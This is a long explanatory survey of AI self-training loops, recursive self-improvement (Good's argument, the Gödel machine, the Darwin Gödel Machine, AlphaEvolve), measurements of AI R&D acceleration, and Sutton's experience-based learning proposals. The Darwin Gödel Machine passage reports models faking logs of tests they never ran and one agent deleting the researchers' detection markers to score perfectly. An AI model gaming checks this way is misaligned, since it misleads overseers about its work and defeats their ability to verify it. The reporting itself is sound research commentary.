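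These results suggest that most training by reward in small models has improved reliability, and that new ability appears with longer training, larger models, unfamiliar subjects or outside help. But on long tasks, becoming reliable at familiar steps can amount to a new ability. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish correctly about 12% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time will do so about 82% of the time. With 200 steps, the first model's chance of success falls to less than one in a billion, and the second's to about 13%.

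### Why the loops stall

A sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Researchers call this kind of difference the generation-verification gap, and a self-training loop depends on it. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 answers are right, and its check accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The check accepts 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted answers are right and the model can learn from them. If the check accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the accepted set would still be 60% right and the model would gain nothing from training on it.

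An interpreter remains useful as a check because it does not share the model's mistakes. When a model marks its own work, the check tends to become less useful, because the model learns to avoid the errors it catches and the remaining errors are mostly ones it misses. R-Zero's use of majority votes has a further problem. As in Condorcet's arithmetic, majority voting makes answers less accurate on questions that most voters get wrong. R-Zero gives the Challenger its highest reward for questions on which only half the answers agree, where the majority is not very trustworthy.

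The difficulty is greater in subjects such as creative writing, where there is no agreed answer. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, surveyed studies of self-play and found that most covered subjects where a program can check the result. They also tested nine language models as judges on 150 examples in which length, formatting or a confident tone might disguise a worse response. Without guidance, the judges' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%. A model trained on such judgments could easily learn to make its answers longer without improving them.

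Explicit marking criteria raised the range substantially, to 64–84%. They partly solve the problem of checking, because writing down what makes a good essay is easier than marking thousands of essays. But someone still has to write sound criteria, and a model trained hard enough to score well may learn to satisfy them without writing well.

A second cause of stalling is model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. When each generation of models trains on text from the one before, rare content gradually disappears. If a phrase appears in 1% of a model's texts and its successor trains on 100 of them, there is a 37% chance that none contains the phrase. If the successor never learns it, the phrase will not appear in the next training set either. Each generation can lose something this way, and only outside material can bring it back.

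The simplest remedy is to keep the original human text in the training set, so that rare phrases remain available. A checker also helps, because the model then trains on its better answers rather than a random sample of everything it writes. However, a checker that tests only for correctness does nothing to preserve variety. If a problem has two good solutions and the model is slightly more likely to produce one, repeated training can eliminate the other. The falling pass@256 scores that Yue and colleagues reported may reflect a mild form of the same loss.

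Yu and colleagues tested a self-training method in which the model produced some of its own answer keys. Over three rounds, the average mathematics score of a 1.5-billion-weight model rose from 37.1 to 40.3, and that of a 7-billion-weight model rose from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds added little or lowered the scores, probably because errors in the answer keys accumulated.

They also measured how varied a model's self-written tasks were, using a score that estimates how many distinct kinds of task a set contains. With no examples to start from, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1. Prompting a model with a collection of existing tasks raised the score to 29.1, higher than the collection's own score of 20.0. Starting from a single example helped much less. A model can apparently write more varied tasks than the ones it is given, but it needs a good supply of examples to do so.

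A large set of new exercises may contain little that is new. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) calls this the diversity illusion. A question about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits looks different from one about cars and their wheels, but both may need the same pair of equations. R-Zero penalized questions with similar wording in the same batch, so the Challenger could avoid the penalty by changing the story or by reusing a question from an earlier round.

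R-Zero's questions became more repetitive during training, even as its penalty for repetition fell. GPT-4o judged 71% of new questions equivalent to earlier ones at first and 84% later. A 4-billion-weight model's average mathematics score rose from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds, then dropped to 42.9 by the fifth.

Li and colleagues added a record of all usable past questions and penalized new ones that were too similar. To judge similarity by method of solution instead of wording, they had a separate model translate each question into a short Python program, with neutral names in place of words like "chickens" or "cars", and then compared the programs. The share of repeated questions fell from 59% to 53% over the run, and the 4-billion-weight model's score kept rising through all five rounds, to 52.6. An 8-billion-weight model reached 56.5, compared with 53.1 for R-Zero after the same number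 of rounds.

This shows that repetition was a major cause of the decline, though more than half of the questions were still repeats. Five rounds are too few to show that the improvement would continue. The method relies on turning questions into programs, so it would be hard to use for essays or negotiations.

### Self-play without an answer key

*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, November 2026) described a way to practice for a problem whose answer nobody can check. The method separately trains two copies of Qwen3-8B, a proposer and a solver. The proposer reads one hard programming problem and writes easier related ones, each with a solution program. A Python interpreter runs these programs to produce answer keys, and the solver practices on the new problems before trying the original.

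In one example, the target problem is to find, for each number in a list, the largest common divisor of any group of a given size that contains it. The practice problems are to count how many numbers each divisor goes into, and then to find the largest divisor shared by enough of the numbers. Together these cover the main steps of the target. The proposer won't necessarily break every problem down this well, but it can adjust based on how the solver did on earlier exercises.

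The proposer's reward is 1 − 2|*r* − ½|, where *r* is the solver's success rate. It is highest for exercises the solver gets right half the time. A 25% success rate gives a reward of 0.5, while Absolute Zero would have given 0.75 for the same exercise.

Yoshiyama and colleagues tested the method on recent programming problems that the original model solved sometimes but less than 70% of the time. Practice raised the share of correct solutions by 35 percentage points, even though there was no way to check answers to the target problems. Most of the gain came in the first ten training steps. The method also had some success when at least two wrong answers were more common than the right one, so majority voting could not find it.

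This is strong evidence against the claim that self-play always needs a verifier for the target task. However, the practice problems still needed a verifier, and programming problems are unusual in that a model can write related exercises with reliable answer keys. The method also barely helped with problems the model had solved in at most 10% of attempts, and the test excluded those it had never solved in 512 attempts. Like most training by reward, it made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Yoshiyama and colleagues expect that problems the model cannot solve at all will need outside information or a much stronger search.

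### Whether a closed loop can create information

Some people think that these loops must stall in the end, because a system that learns only from its own output cannot create information. The argument relies on a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Suppose Z depends on X only through Y. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. X is the world, Y is the text that people have written about it, and Z is a model trained on that text. The model cannot contain more information about the world than the text does. Training the model on a million exercises it has written does not raise this limit, because the exercises also depend on the world only through the text. Random choices make the exercises more varied but add no information about the world.

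If a tenant's heating broke down last winter and no text contains any trace of it, a model cannot discover this by questioning itself. It could write a thousand convincing court files about the case, but they would all be guesses. More practice might make it more confident in a wrong guess.

But the theorem doesn't account for how hard information is to use. The number 8,051 is the product of two primes, 83 and 97. Mathematically, anyone who has the number already has full information about its factors, since no other pair of primes has that product. In practice, someone has to work them out. The inequality's measure of information ignores this work, so by that measure a person who has done the calculation is no better informed than a person who hasn't.

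AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level from rules that fit on a page. This did not violate the theorem, because everything it learned followed from those rules, even though nobody could have seen it just by reading them. Similarly, the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 followed from existing mathematics. A closed loop can therefore make a model much more capable in subjects where the answers follow from what is already available. It can also store the results of long calculations in the model, so that later problems take less work.

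An outside checker changes the argument in another way. The model now depends on the world through the checker's verdicts as well as through the original text, so the chain in the theorem no longer describes the system. The amount of information in a right-or-wrong verdict depends on how predictable it is. If an answer is right with probability *q*, the verdict provides on average

−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

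bits. This is 1 bit when *q* is 50%, only 0.08 bits when it is 1%, and zero when the result is certain. Exercises of middling difficulty are therefore the most informative, which is one reason to reward a proposer for writing them. By the same measure, a model that almost never succeeds learns very slowly from verdicts alone, while a single worked solution from a teacher can contain hundreds of useful bits. That helps to explain why 20 solutions a round made such a difference in the experiments by Cai and colleagues.

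Not every checker provides information about the world. A Python interpreter's output follows from the program and the rules of the language, so it is another computation. It is useful because it is reliable and does not share the model's errors. R-Zero's majority vote is also a computation, but it comes from the model itself and can repeat the model's mistakes. A thermometer, a customer or a judge can provide information that no amount of reasoning from existing text would reveal. For example, a system that sets itself exercises about leases still needs reports from tenants to learn whether those in a particular city usually get their deposits back.

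## Systems that improve their own code and carry out AI research, 1965 to 2026

A language model that trains on exercises it has set itself still uses the training method that people wrote. A more ambitious proposal is to let the system rewrite the method too. If the improved system is better at making improvements, the process can repeat. This is called recursive self-improvement.

### Good's argument

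I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, set out the best-known version of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
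4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step is less secure than it looks. A machine that surpasses people at design can design better machines than people can, but not necessarily one better than itself. The fourth step also assumes that improvements do not shrink too quickly. If the first redesign added 10 points to some measure of intelligence, and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never reach 20.

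The argument also starts from a machine that is already better than people at everything, so it does not explain how a narrow system could become general. Good expected people to build the first such machine and thought they would need to understand the human brain or human thought better before they could.

But the argument relies only on the ability to design machines. It could therefore start from a narrow program that was good only at AI research, since that program might design systems much broader than itself. The program would still need a way to tell which of its designs were more general.

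### The Gödel machine

A system that edits its own code can easily damage it, as EURISKO did. In 2003 Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, which would avoid this by changing its code only after proving that the change was worthwhile.

A Gödel machine does its ordinary work while part of its program searches for proofs. It starts with axioms, which are formal statements describing its hardware, its code, its environment and the rewards it can earn. The search looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

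u(make the rewrite now) > u(keep the present code and continue searching)

where *u* is the total reward the machine can expect for the rest of its working life. The rewrite may change any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs.

Suppose a delivery machine earns a point for every parcel, takes 10 seconds to deliver each one and has 1,000 seconds left. A rewrite of its code would take 100 seconds to install and cut the time per parcel to 8 seconds. The machine would earn 100 points with the old code and 900/8, or about 112, if it switched, so it should switch. With only 400 seconds left, it would earn 40 points with the old code and 37.5 if it switched, so it should keep the old code.

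The full value of keeping the old code also includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so Schmidhuber could show that a rewrite the machine accepts is the best choice available to it, provided that the machine's axioms are true.

The proofs are hard to find. One search method that Schmidhuber suggested tries every possible proof-writing program and gives a program of *n* bits about 1/2ⁿ of the available time. If the right program is 60 bits long, about as much as eight letters of text, and needs one second to run, the search takes about 2⁶⁰ seconds, or 37 billion years. A better search could be faster, but the axioms would also be hard to write. The delivery machine would need a formal description of traffic, and a system that reviewed leases would need a formal definition of a good review. Nobody knows how to prove that a particular change to a large neural network will make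 it better at such work.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem sets a further limit. A consistent formal system that includes arithmetic cannot prove every true statement, so there may be useful rewrites that the machine could never prove useful. In practice, the computation required for the search would stop the machine long before it reached this limit.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests whether its changes help instead of proving that they do. It improves a coding agent by changing the agent's harness, the software that gives the language model its tools, but not the model itself.

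In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. A language model reads the record of a task the agent failed and suggests a new feature. The agent then writes that feature into a copy of its own code. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The system picks agents at random, with a chance proportional to

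1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where *a* is the agent's score, from 0 to 1, and *n* is the number of working agents already made from it. An agent that scores 50% and has four offspring has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that scores 40% and has none has a weight of 0.27, so the system is almost three times as likely to pick it. As with POET's walkers, mediocre agents can be useful starting points. The ancestors of the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent included some that scored worse than their own parents.

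After 80 rounds with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the changes, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to repair. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system did worse when the researchers built each new agent only from the latest one, or when they had the original agent write all the changes. The second result matters more for recursive self-improvement because it suggests that agents that were better at programming also made better changes.

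The best agent had acquired features such as viewing only part of a file, making smaller edits, and writing several solutions before choosing one. These features also helped when the agent used other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the improved one scored 59.5%. Changes that the system had developed using only Python tasks also raised scores on tasks in Rust, C++ and Go.

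This transfer is useful, but it is all within programming. A better way of viewing files, for example, would not help an agent judge whether a rent increase was fair. The model's weights never changed, and people wrote the rules for choosing agents and supplied the tests used to decide whether an agent had improved.

The tests could also be gamed, a problem Lenat would have recognized. The model sometimes wrote a false record of its code passing tests it had never run. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded agents for avoiding this, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false records.

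### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, applied a similar search to other people's programs. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. Gemini models propose edits, the function scores each new version, and a database stores good and varied versions for further editing.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers, one fewer than the German mathematician Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovered on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

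AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and has also helped make Gemini's training faster. It sped up a calculation used in the training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. But if algorithms become about three times as efficient every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a 1% saving equals only about three days of ordinary progress.

AlphaEvolve needs an automatic score because it tries too many programs for people to judge. This suits matrix multiplication, where a computer can check the answer exactly. It would also suit a search for faster ways to train a model to a given level of performance. A search for a model that learns unfamiliar tasks well would need a score for that ability, and might find models that score well without having it.

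### When a loop speeds up

Even with a good score, later improvements may be harder to find than earlier ones. Economists use growth models to study this effect. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, describes several in a note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which two of its researchers wrote with seven other economists.

Software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work that a given set of computers can do. In the simplest model, it doubles *r* times each time cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers, doubling software efficiency also doubles the speed of research.

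Suppose the first doubling of cumulative research takes 12 months and *r* is 1.5. Efficiency then rises by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. The next doubling needs twice as much research, but the work goes 2.8 times as fast, so it takes 12 × 2/2.8, or about 8.5 months. If *r* is 0.5, efficiency rises by a factor of only 1.4, and the next doubling takes about 17 months. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before.

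| Doubling of cumulative research | Months needed if r = 1.5 | Months needed if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 17 |
| Third | 6 | 24 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 34 |
| Fifth | 3 | 48 |
| Total time | 34 | 135 |
| Final gain in efficiency | 181 times | 5.7 times |

When *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. Doublings get faster only if *r* is greater than 1. With an *r* of 1.5, the model predicts infinite efficiency after about 41 months, which is impossible, so some limit would have to take effect before then. With an *r* of 0.5, the system keeps improving itself forever but ever more slowly, so recursive self-improvement does not have to produce Good's explosion.

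In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated *r* from the history of software. They got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and more than 1 for some other kinds of software, with wide margins of error. *The AI explosion might never happen* summarizes a forecast by Tom Davidson, whose model also allows the software loop either to run away or to fade. His median estimate was that AI would take 2.9 years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, with an 80% chance of it taking between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

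The simple model leaves out experiments, which require computing power that faster thinking does not supply. If research effort depends equally on labor and computing power, then with computing power fixed, it grows only with the square root of labor. Four times the labor then doubles the pace, and the loop speeds up only if *r* is greater than 2. More efficient software may also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, which would bring the threshold back toward 1. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about how far the threshold would fall.

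### Measurements at Anthropic and Google

By 2026 AI was doing enough research inside the leading companies for outsiders to look for its effect. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

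The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Possible reasons are that the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models and that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

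METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought that other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders cannot properly check METR's attribution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Public evidence for the speedup at Anthropic is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI caused it.

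Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why AI would have to speed up researchers by much more than twofold to double the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Progress comes from better software and more training compute. If each used to contribute half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times. If labor and experiments matter equally, labor must rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

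Cotra considers the findings alarming because a self-reinforcing speed-up could lead to superintelligence within a year. But if ten times the labor only doubles the pace, as in the same calculation, AI has to keep getting much more useful to researchers for progress to keep accelerating. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

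Google came to a different conclusion about its own work, writing in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the research, but people remained involved.

In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this meant AI helped researchers design architectures, adjust settings, generate training data and debug later models. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process ran on its own.

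The two statements are compatible. If AI doubles what Google's researchers get done in a year, but the next improvement takes twice as much work as the last, AI deserves much of the credit for that improvement even though progress is no faster than before. Kavukcuoglu was also describing all four Gemini 4 models, three of which came out after Argon. He gave no measurement showing whether the pace had changed in those few weeks.

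### Whether the loop can sustain itself

The writer Ramez Naam had argued in September that the loop was much too weak to run away. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimated that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If the loop needs a strength of 1 to sustain itself, its current strength would be about 0.1 to 0.2. In the simple model, if *r* is 0.2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the second would take 21 months and the third 36.

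Naam expects AI to progress very fast by the standards of almost any other technology. But he argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, that ideas are getting harder to find, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He also calls for better data and admits that he may be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Naam also saw no sign of acceleration, but METR's findings are evidence against that part of his case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that people outside the companies could have missed the acceleration because the public models are consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Anthropic's unreleased models, however, make a continuing acceleration much harder to dismiss.

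Naam's main claim still stands, because a faster pace does not show that the loop can sustain itself. If a company automated half of its researchers' routine work in one year, its progress would speed up, perhaps a great deal, even if *r* were only 0.5. The pace would then rise further only if the improved AI sped up research more than the growing difficulty slowed it. Comparing one year with an earlier period cannot distinguish a one-time speedup from the start of an explosion. Several more years of such measurements might, as long as they separated the effect of AI from that of extra chips and staff.

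Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. Models would become central to AI development, but adding more agents and computing power would bring more repetition and waste. METR did not find an obvious bottleneck, which is evidence against this prediction for the next year, although Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

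### Breadth or depth

None of these measurements tracks generality directly. METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and Lorica cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but noted that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify. Epoch AI wanted more benchmarks from outside programming and mathematics.

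According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the length of tasks that models could reliably complete grew from about four minutes of human work in March 2024 to about 12 hours two years later. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimated that the public models of March 2026 could succeed half the time at easily checked software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years. The second estimate assumed a generous budget and carefully designed supporting software, so the two are not directly comparable, but the size of the gap suggests that models can do far longer tasks when they can test their own work as they go.

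Narrow skill in AI research could still lead to broad ability, because the research produces AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. He expects the progress that follows to produce systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He bases this partly on how quickly AI has advanced in subjects where answers can be verified.

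Patel concedes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. Those abilities are close to what Chollet means by intelligence. People get better at a new job over several months by noticing what works, and Patel has long argued that models cannot yet do this well. If automated researchers found a method that gave models this ability, success in one technical field would have made AI more general.

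Parts of that research would suit an automatic loop because a program can measure how fast a model trains or how well it predicts text. AlphaEvolve has already made training faster. Learning on the job is harder to score, since a fair test might take months and depend on colleagues' opinions. So far, most published gains have deepened ability in fields where programs can check the work. Those fields include much of AI research, but perhaps not the part that would make a narrow system general.

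## Proposals to learn from experience instead of human data, 2022 to 2026

Richard Sutton, who developed the temporal-difference learning used to train TD-Gammon, thinks intelligence comes from learning on the job. Most AI companies treat such learning as a feature to add to systems trained on human text. Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, wants to build an agent that starts with no knowledge of the world and never stops learning from its own actions.

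### The Alberta Plan

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) sets out a 5-to-10-year program of twelve steps toward an agent that learns from experience. The agent receives observations and a reward, outputs actions, and has to learn everything from these three signals. It has no separate training period, unlike a language model, which normally learns before release and whose weights then stay fixed while people use it.

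The first six steps rebuild the standard methods of reinforcement learning so that they can run indefinitely. Later steps add planning and assemble complete agents. The plan starts with a very simple problem, predicting a number from a fixed set of inputs while the right answer slowly changes. Even here, it isn't obvious how large each correction should be. Tesauro's formula used one learning rate, α, for every weight. A method that Sutton published in 1992, which *Learning to Forget* (2026) reproduces, gives each weight its own:

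βᵢ ← βᵢ + θ δ xᵢ hᵢ

αᵢ = exp(βᵢ)

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ δ xᵢ

Here δ is the prediction error, xᵢ is the input that the weight wᵢ multiplies, θ is a small constant, and hᵢ is a fading record of recent changes to the weight. If θ is 0.1, the input is 1, the record is 0.5 and the error is 2, then βᵢ rises by 0.1 and the learning rate by about 11%. With an error of −2, the rate would fall by about 10%. Repeated corrections in one direction suggest that a weight is lagging behind a real change and should move faster, while corrections that keep canceling out suggest noise.

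### Why human data might set a ceiling

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, joined Sutton in applying these ideas to the whole field in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They accept that human text gave AI a breadth that self-play in simulators never did. But they expect developers to run out of text good enough to improve a strong model, and they point out that existing text doesn't contain theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet.

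Silver and Sutton also think human judgment limits what a model can learn from reward. If an expert rates cake recipes by reading them, a model will never be rewarded for a combination that sounds awful but tastes good. They would have someone eat the cake and say how it tasted. They call this a grounded reward because it measures what an action led to. People can still supply it, but only after seeing the consequences.

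Text also passes on mistaken ways of thinking. A model trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago might have treated a physical problem in Newtonian terms, and Silver and Sutton argue that it would have needed experiments to move beyond them.

The main example in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. This shows how much a system can add to human data through practice. But AlphaProof still needed the human proofs to start, and answers can be checked much more reliably in mathematics than in most other fields.

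The Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 was new, but it came from a company whose models are first trained on human text. This is compatible with Silver and Sutton's claim that imitating people is not enough by itself. It fits less well with Sutton's stronger view, reported in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), that language models are a "dead end" for superintelligence.

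### How OaK would work

Sutton's OaK, short for options and knowledge, is a design for an agent that learns only from experience. An option is a way of behaving combined with a rule for when to stop, and knowledge is what the agent has learned about where its options lead. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) lists five steps by which the agent builds this knowledge.

A household robot might earn 20 points when its owner receives a cup of tea, and lose 1 point for each minute of work and 3 for a spill.

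1. **Feature.** The robot summarizes what it senses as a set of features. One of them is high when the water in the kettle is hot. The robot ranks its features by how useful they seem and selects this one.
2. **Subproblem.** The robot sets itself the problem of making the feature high. It adds an imaginary bonus, say 8 points, for stopping when the water is hot. The ordinary penalties still apply.
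3. **Option.** The robot learns a solution by trial and error. A careful method takes 4 minutes and scores 8 − 4 = 4. A hurried one takes 3 minutes but spills water, so it scores 8 − 3 − 3 = 2. The robot settles on the careful method and stops when the water is hot.
4. **Model.** The robot learns to predict the result of using the option, which is hot water after about 4 minutes at a cost of 4 points.
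5. **Planning.** The robot combines this prediction with those for brewing tea (3 minutes) and carrying it to the owner (1 minute). It expects 20 − 8 = 12 points, so the job is worth doing.

At ten motor commands a second, the job takes 4,800 commands, but the plan has only three steps. If the owner later starts rewarding soup, the robot can use the hot-water option in a new plan without relearning it.

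The agent carries out all five steps continually and tracks how useful each result is. It might combine "hot water" and "clean mug" into a new feature, "ready to brew", and base another option on it. If it has also learned to make the refrigerator hum, and this never helps with a plan, it deletes that option and tries another feature. Schmidhuber's curious learner had no such test of usefulness.

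Sutton also wants the model to cover much larger questions. In a July 2026 talk in Shanghai, he gave the example of predicting whether accepting a job would make someone happy, as 胡 (2026) reported in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*. He thinks it is a mistake to equate world models with low-level physics simulators.

Nobody can build the full OaK design yet. According to The Tech, Sutton told an audience at MIT in May 2026 that OaK needs reliable continual learning, which researchers have sought for 40 years, and that the lack of it was the main reason he had no large-scale examples to show. In the same lecture, he said that creating new features from old ones was another unsolved problem. In an earlier talk, according to notes by the blogger galtay, Sutton rated progress on the parts of OaK from "seems done" to "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal". In Shanghai, he said that AGI might take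 another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

Creating features may be the harder of the two problems. The tea example assumed that the robot already had a feature for hot water, but a robot that starts with only camera images and touch sensors would have to invent it. From 1,000 existing features it could form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, nearly all of no use. Lenat's AM had a similar problem when its new concepts became useless. OaK could at least discard bad features by testing them in plans, but each test takes time because the robot must first learn an option and a model.

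Some researchers also see a conflict between OaK and Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argues that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat systems with built-in human knowledge. Jake Beck, speaking to the podcast TalkRL just after the 2025 talk, found it odd that Sutton had warned against building in structure and then proposed so much of it. Sutton could reply that OaK contains a method for learning and no facts about the world. Still, its five steps are one person's idea of how a mind should organize itself, and a simpler learner with more computing power might do better.

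### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed argue that an agent has to keep learning because the world is far more complex than any agent can be, an idea they call the big world hypothesis. In Sequoia Capital's interview with both men, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls the hypothesis obvious, since the world contains many other agents with minds of their own. Every agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in.

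Suppose a robot has enough memory to learn the habits of 10 households in a town of 10,000. If its makers train it on the whole town and then fix its weights, it can store little beyond what most households have in common. If it keeps learning instead, it can use its memory for the household it works for, and learn another household's habits when it moves.

Sutton and Javed think that synthetic training data cannot solve this problem. A simulation is far smaller than the world, and they argue that people have to decide what goes into it. Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to compare those simulations with real roads and repair them repeatedly, and that an agent should be able to repair its own model in the same way.

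Javed's point about human experts is weaker now that systems such as SPADE write their own training environments. But SPADE still drew on human documents, and an agent can't learn where a particular family keeps its mugs by practicing in a simulated kitchen. The hypothesis makes a good case for learning after release, though it does not show that the agent should know nothing beforehand.

### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

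Continual learning is difficult partly because a neural network uses the same weights for many things, so learning something new may make it worse at something it learned earlier. Lecture slides from the University of Alberta call this catastrophic forgetting and cite 1989 work on it by McCloskey and Cohen.

For example, a robot might predict how many minutes a container of water will take to boil by adding one weight for "holds water" and another for "electric". It has learned weights of 2 and 2, which correctly predict 4 minutes for an electric kettle. It then practices only with a pan on the stove, which takes 10 minutes. Training raises the first weight to 10 and leaves the second at 2, so the robot now predicts 12 minutes for the kettle. Weights of 10 and −6 would be right for both, but practice with the pan alone doesn't move the second weight toward −6. The usual remedy is replay,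 which mixes stored old examples with new ones.

Loss of plasticity is a different problem, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning new things. A network starts with small random weights, which make its units respond in many different ways. Long training can leave some units permanently inactive, make others nearly identical and let some weights grow very large. The network then has fewer distinct responses to use in learning something new.

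Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024. They took 1,000 kinds of object from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and trained a network to distinguish one pair after another. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear network achieves. The researchers chose the pairs at random, so the later tasks were no harder.

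Their solution, continual backpropagation, trains the network in the usual way but regularly replaces a few of its least useful units. It measures a unit's usefulness with a running average of

|output| × the sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights

A unit with a typical output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 scores 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3. If a layer has 1,000 units and the method replaces one in 10,000 at each update, it replaces one unit every ten updates on average. The new unit gets random incoming weights, which restore some variety. Its outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb the network, and the method protects it from replacement until it has had time to become useful.

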